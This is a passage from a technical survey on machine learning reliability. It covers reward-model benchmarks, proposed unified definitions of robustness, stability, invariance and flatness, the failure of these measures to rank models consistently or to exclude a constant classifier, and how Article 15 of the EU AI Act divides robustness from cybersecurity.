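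Language models trained with the more stable reward model also gave better answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that wrote the paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be stronger evidence.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) evaluates a causal training method on reWordBench, which it treats as a test of invariance to harmless edits. The same text benchmark can therefore test either robustness to small perturbations or invariance. These properties are harder to separate for text than for images, where a norm distinguishes a faint change to the pixels from a new background.

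### Reward models on new prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Scores were about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The drop may reflect a failure under distribution shift, but the test format also changed. Each prompt usually has one correct answer and three wrong ones, instead of one of each. A model that scores the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The format alone could therefore explain much of the drop, although real errors are unlikely to be independent.

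The results by type of task are more informative, because every model gets the same prompts. The table shows four of the models, all from 2025 or earlier. "Precise" prompts include a strict instruction, such as avoiding the letter u.

| Model | Precise | Factual | Safety | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 66.3 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 54.4 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 82.1 |
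| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 79.5 |
| QRM (Gemma 2 27B) | 37.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 70.0 | 76.7 |

The average also includes two other types of task. LMUnit has a higher average than Gemini but a lower score on its weakest type, so ranking them by worst-group risk would reverse their order. However, there are only 160 precise prompts, so each score in that column has a margin of error of more than seven points, about as large as the difference between the two models' scores.

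Malik and colleagues checked that their prompts did not overlap with twenty common evaluations. This removes one kind of leak, but the prompts may still not be a new environment for a model pretrained on similar conversations. Later uses can weaken the test further. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of the prompts to develop written guidance for models that judge answers, then tests those models on the remaining prompts, which are of the same types.

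These scores predict practical value better for some uses of a reward model than for others. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. The average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model, and the relation mostly disappeared. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, while some of the highest-scoring models gave poor ones.

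The poor results occurred when the reward model and the language model came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. During training, the reward model judges answers that the language model produces, so the distribution of those answers depends on both models and changes as training proceeds. A fixed set of prompts and answers cannot measure risk on that distribution in advance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to follow the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one for their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

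## Proposals for a common definition of reliability

Each of the four measures can miss a failure that another would detect, so a hospital or developer that wants one standard of reliability has reason to look for a definition that covers all four properties. Researchers have proposed several. Such a definition should rank models in the same order whichever property one measures. It should also exclude a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, because that classifier gets a whole class wrong even though no alteration to a picture can change its answer.

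A common definition of reliability can cover several properties without ranking models consistently. Two properties have a shared form if both can be defined by filling in the same template differently. They have a shared quantity if one number measures both, so that a model with more of one must have more of the other. A patient's temperature and blood pressure have a shared form, because each can lie within a normal range, but they have no shared quantity, because a doctor cannot work out one from the other.

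### Four connected properties

Yu and colleagues group distributional robustness, stability, invariance and flatness because all four are ways to assess a model when no data from the new setting is available and one can examine only the model and its training data. With labelled data from the new setting, one can test the model directly. With only unlabelled data, one can estimate its accuracy, for example from how often separately trained models agree.

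The links among the four concepts vary in strength. Stability is distributional robustness with the objective and the constraint exchanged. Yu and colleagues describe invariance as a milder form of causality and as a special case of distributional robustness, which is true under the assumptions of the minimax theorems. They connect flatness to the others only loosely, as a property of the model's immediate surroundings, and write that these links are still under investigation.

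The survey's list of properties leaves out adversarial robustness. It defines stability as the smallest shift of a whole distribution that makes performance unacceptable, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the smallest change to one input that alters a prediction. The survey's formula for distributional robustness could be used to add adversarial robustness, since the formula allows a Wasserstein distance and adversarial training is a case of DRO. But the survey gives each property its own formula and proposes no common one, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a definition.

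### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, do propose a definition. They argue that robustness is a relation, so calling a model robust says little until one fills in four places:

- The target is what should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy in use.
- The modifier is what varies, such as the machine that takes the X-rays.
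- The domain is the range of variation that matters, such as the machines a hospital might buy.
- The tolerance is how much the target may change, such as five percentage points.

The target T is robust to the modifier M if

d(T, T after do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain

where d measures the change in the target, α is the tolerance, and do(M = m) means that somebody sets the modifier to m from outside. The user has to choose the domain and the tolerance. No domain suits every purpose, because some distribution will defeat any model. The tolerance should be much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

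Freiesleben and Grote apply the relation to distribution shifts and adversarial attacks. It can also describe invariance and flatness.

| Property | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group risk | Average loss | Shares of the groups | All mixtures of the groups | Largest acceptable rise in loss |
| Minimal adversarial perturbation | Prediction for one picture | Pixels | Changes up to a given size | None |
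| Invariance | Relation between features and label | Environment | All environments considered | None |
| Sharpness | Training loss | Weights | All weights within ρ | Largest acceptable rise in loss |

The fit is not perfect. The relation either holds or fails for a fixed domain, so recovering the minimal adversarial perturbation requires widening the domain until the prediction changes. For invariance, the target is a relation in the data rather than something the model produces. Freiesleben and Grote do not discuss small weight changes as a threat to performance, but they allow almost anything in the process of building and using a model to be a modifier, provided it comes before the target.

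Worst-group risk fits less well than the table suggests, because the relation concerns how much a model's error changes, while worst-group risk is the level of error in the worst group. Suppose model A gets 30% of every group wrong, while model B gets 2% wrong in three groups and 15% wrong in a fourth that makes up about 1% of the training data. Changing the mixture of groups leaves A's error rate at 30% but can raise B's by about 13 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, A is robust under the relation and B is not, even though B is more accurate in every group.

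Freiesleben and Grote's relation also covers much more than the four properties. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) points out that robustness tests take one trained model as given, and that retraining may produce a model that measures something different. All four properties have this limitation, and the versions of BERT that differed only in random seed show why it matters. The relation can include this problem if the training run is the modifier. It can also describe whether an explanation of a model's decision stays the same when the input changes slightly.

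The breadth of Freiesleben and Grote's template supports their claim that robustness is more than a vague label for unrelated phenomena. Researchers who study testing software already use a narrower version. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), robustness means that performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under both attacks and other input changes. But Freiesleben and Grote's template also fits a dependable coffee machine, one of their everyday examples, so it cannot show that resistance to attack helps a model perform well at a new hospital.

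### Reference distribution, uncertainty set and rule

A more mathematical proposal comes from Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They describe training methods with one formula:

min over f of [ rule over Q in U(P_ref) of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)] ]

The reference distribution P_ref is the training data or an altered version of it. The uncertainty set U contains distributions near the reference. The rule picks out either the highest risk in the set, which suits future shifts, or the lowest, which suits training data that somebody may have corrupted, because the distribution with the lowest risk may be closer to the clean data.

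ERM uses the training data as the reference, and its set contains only that reference. DRO uses a larger set and takes the highest risk over it, and group DRO does the same with a set of mixtures of groups. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, differs from ERM only in its reference. The main table of methods omits adversarial training, but an appendix describes it as a special case of Wasserstein DRO.

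That table omits invariance and flatness. Invariance partly fits the formula, because the uncertainty set could contain every distribution that some class of interventions can produce, as in the minimax theorems. However, that set is not a neighbourhood of the reference distribution in any of the usual distances, and the test for invariance checks an equality across environments rather than measuring a risk. Flatness does not fit the formula as it stands and would need an additional uncertainty set of models, because SAM varies the model and the formula varies only the data distribution Q.

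The common formula makes it possible to ask whether two methods do the same thing. For a linear model with an intercept and squared error, Hanselle and colleagues show that

Mixup risk = (1 − 2c) · ERM risk + 2c · (average error)²

where c depends on how Mixup chooses the proportions of each blend. The ERM solution makes the average error zero, so it also minimises the Mixup risk, and Mixup alone changes nothing.

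Adding random noise to the inputs of this model amounts to a penalty γ on the squared weights. Mixup multiplies the ERM risk by 1 − 2c and leaves the penalty unchanged. Combining the two is therefore redundant, because noise alone with a penalty of γ/(1 − 2c) has the same solution. If Mixup draws its proportions uniformly between 0 and 1, c is 1/6, and Mixup plus noise with a penalty of 0.10 has the same solution as noise alone with a penalty of 0.15.

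The result depends on the loss. Hanselle and colleagues give a counterexample with cross-entropy and eight training examples. One of the four examples with x = −1 is positive, as are three of the four with x = 1. ERM gives a slope of log 3, or about 1.10, while Mixup gives a smaller one. So whether two methods are interchangeable can depend on the model, not only on the formula they share.

### Combining methods within the framework

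Hanselle and colleagues also built a training program in which users can turn each method on or off. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 19 kinds of corruption. In a second experiment, they trained a reward model on people's preferences for helpful answers and tested it on preferences for harmless ones. The table gives error rates for the best single method and the best combination, according to the data they used to choose between the candidates. ERM's error rates were 25.1% and 49.0%.

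| Data used to choose | Pictures, single method | Pictures, combination | Answers, single method | Answers, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation data | 24.4% | 24.0% | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| Other groups of corruptions | 16.7% | 14.8% | – | – |
| Data with the same shift | 14.0% | 12.2% | 38.6% | 32.1% |

Combining methods helped much less than having the right data to choose with. Ordinary validation data were a poor basis for choosing even between single methods. Adversarial training alone, with its strength set on ordinary pictures, had an error rate of 19.5% on corrupted ones, and random noise alone had 38.8% on the preference test. But using the same kind of data to choose between methods led to other choices, with error rates of 24.4% and 48.0% on those two tests.

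Hanselle and colleagues call the adversarial method Wasserstein DRO, but their program moves each input by at most a fixed distance, which is ordinary adversarial training. The method succeeded on corrupted pictures, adding to the conflicting results about corruption from earlier experiments. Across the combinations they tried, including the method reduced error on 15 of the 19 corruptions but raised it by 2.6 points on fog and 6.2 points on changes of contrast.

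A weakness of the preference test is that the shift affected only the reward model's small scoring network. That network scored answers using the features of an existing network, whose training data had included examples from the same collection.

### Stability under interventions

Causal accounts define properties such as robustness, fairness and privacy by what changes in the data-generating process. The position paper *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth et al., 2026) calls a model invariant to a set of changes if its behaviour or performance stays stable across all the distributions those changes produce. Under this definition, robustness requires stability across environments, fairness requires it when a protected attribute such as age changes, and privacy requires it when one person's data enter or leave the training set.

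Worst-group risk and causal invariance fit this account directly. Adversarial perturbations fit the general definition, which allows changes to inputs, but Binkyte and colleagues do not treat them separately. Flatness does not fit, because a model's weights are not part of the process that generates the data. Privacy is the nearest case, since a change to the training set can change the weights, but stability when one patient is missing from the training set differs from stability under every small change to the weights.

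The account is most useful for explaining conflicts. Any feature that predicts the label can improve accuracy on the training distribution, but a robust model cannot rely on features whose relation to the label changes. Binkyte and colleagues argue that a causal graph shows which requirements can be met together. Their example uses synthetic data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. Laboratory results are a legitimate predictor, insurance type is an unfair stand-in for age, and each hospital's data contain their own measurement artefacts. A model that used the graph to drop the unsuitable variables scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A model with only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from many hospitals, did better at a hospital outside its training data. The simulation used one causal model, which the researchers chose to make the conflicts clear,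 so it does not show how often a graph would help.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) specifies the changes more precisely by marking which arrows in a causal graph may vary between environments. One of its examples is a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital sent such patients straight to intensive care. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, it would wrongly rate these patients as low-risk. The arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable, so a stable predictor must not depend on it.

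Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, explicitly include adversarial robustness. They trace failures of robustness, security, fairness and interpretability to misleading features in the training data, and sort the remedies by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning (association, intervention and counterfactuals). However, failures with the same source may still need different remedies. In the experiments of Moayeri and colleagues, training against ℓ2 attacks made networks rely more on backgrounds.

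Even invariance has no single version that suits every problem. In *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) find that different popular methods enforce the right kind of invariance for different causal structures. They conclude that one should choose a method that matches the problem's causal structure, which requires knowing something about that structure beforehand.

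### Do the definitions rank models consistently?

None of these proposals gives a single ranking of networks by reliability. The network CARD-Deck beat a standard adversarially trained network on shifted images but did far worse when those images were also attacked. Freiesleben and Grote's relation describes both tests, with corruptions as the modifier in one and corruptions plus attacks in the other, but it does not determine which network is more reliable. Sharpness is an even worse basis for a ranking, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing any prediction.

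This is expected under the causal accounts. If two requirements conflict, as in the solvable regression model, no single predictor can best satisfy both. Subbaswamy and colleagues find a similar conflict within distribution shift itself, because a stable predictor limits the worst case but can do worse in the average environment.

One could force a ranking by combining the measures, for example by taking the highest error rate in any group under attack:

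max over groups g of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error on x + δ | group g ]

Suppose model A's worst-group error is 10% without an attack and 70% with one, while model B's is 25% and 45%. A ranks first when ε is zero, and B ranks first when ε equals the attack's budget. The formula gives one number, but the ranking depends on the choice of ε. The same problem arose when Blanchet and colleagues combined moving data points with reweighting them.

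Such choices depend on how people will use the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists ten matters to settle before estimating a system's reliability. Robustness to small input changes is only one of them, along with others such as what counts as a failure, how severe it is, how people use the system, and whether the estimate still applies to a new version. A low minimal perturbation matters far more when a fraudster can try a thousand times than when nobody has a motive to attack.

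### A classifier that always gives the same answer

In the study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the X-rays from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A classifier that labeled every X-ray "no pneumonia" would be right about 99% of the time at both hospitals but would miss every patient with the disease.

It does well on almost every measure of robustness:

- It has no adversarial perturbation of any size.
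- If the loss is the error rate, its sharpness can be exactly zero, because small enough changes to the weights flip none of its answers.
- Its relation to the label is almost the same in both hospitals. If 1 stands for pneumonia and 0 for its absence, always predicting 0 also has an IRM penalty of exactly zero for squared error.
- With a limit of 10% on the error rate, its stability at NIH is 0.128. A useful classifier with a 5% error rate scores only 0.021.
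- If the groups are the two hospitals, its worst-group error rate is 1.2%.

Worst-group risk reveals the classifier's failure only if the groups also separate sick patients from healthy ones, in which case its worst-group error rate is 100%. The groups in Waterbirds separate the classes, so a classifier that always answers "landbird" also has a worst-group error rate of 100%. It gets every waterbird wrong, even though it gets 76.8% of the training pictures right.

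The general definitions have the same gap. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) call a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of that point. A constant classifier meets this condition everywhere. Hanselle and colleagues' formula minimises a risk, which penalises wrong answers, but that may not close the gap. Under attacks that cannot alter labels, the constant classifier's error rate at NIH stays at 1.2% whatever the attack budget. A classifier with an error rate of 1% on ordinary pictures and 5% under attack would rank below it.

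A causal criterion can even select the constant classifier. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an example in which a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and from stylistic features such as its text and colouring. Style differs between departments, and the department was not recorded. In the causal graph, conditioning on either the X-ray or its style lets the unstable differences between departments affect the prediction. The only stable distribution that ordinary conditioning can give is therefore P(Y), the overall rate of pneumonia, which gives every patient the same prediction. Keeping the useful information in the X-ray requires estimating the effect of an intervention that sets the style, which takes causal knowledge as well as data.

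Freiesleben and Grote address the problem most directly. They say that robustness is trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target, and that an analysis of a model's robustness makes sense only if the model already performs well enough on data like its training data. This precondition excludes the constant classifier if "well enough" means finding most of the sick patients, but not if it means 95% average accuracy. A definition of reliability must therefore separately require adequate performance in each class, because stability does not guarantee it.

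### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The choice of definition can have legal consequences, because Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act became law in 2024, and this requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

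The article treats robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience to attempts by unauthorised people to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, and mentions inputs designed to cause a mistake. Adversarial examples therefore come under cybersecurity, while a change of scanner or patients seems to come under robustness. Neither paragraph mentions invariance or flatness.

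This division depends on who causes a change, whereas the mathematical definitions depend on what changes and by how much. If a technician uses a new style of left and right marker and a model starts to diagnose COVID-19, the problem seems to fall under paragraph 4. If somebody pastes in the same marker to obtain a false diagnosis, it falls under paragraph 5. The tests for the two cases should differ, even though the pixels may be identical, because the attacker can search for the most damaging change and the technician does not.

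Audit frameworks may divide these categories differently. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) links its reliability category to Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. It defines the category by incorrect or inconsistent outputs and by failure to maintain acceptable performance under expected conditions and perturbations. An auditor who read "perturbations" as including attacks might accept one robustness score for both paragraphs. With a network like CARD-Deck, the auditor would then see a high score on corrupted pictures and miss an almost complete failure under attack.
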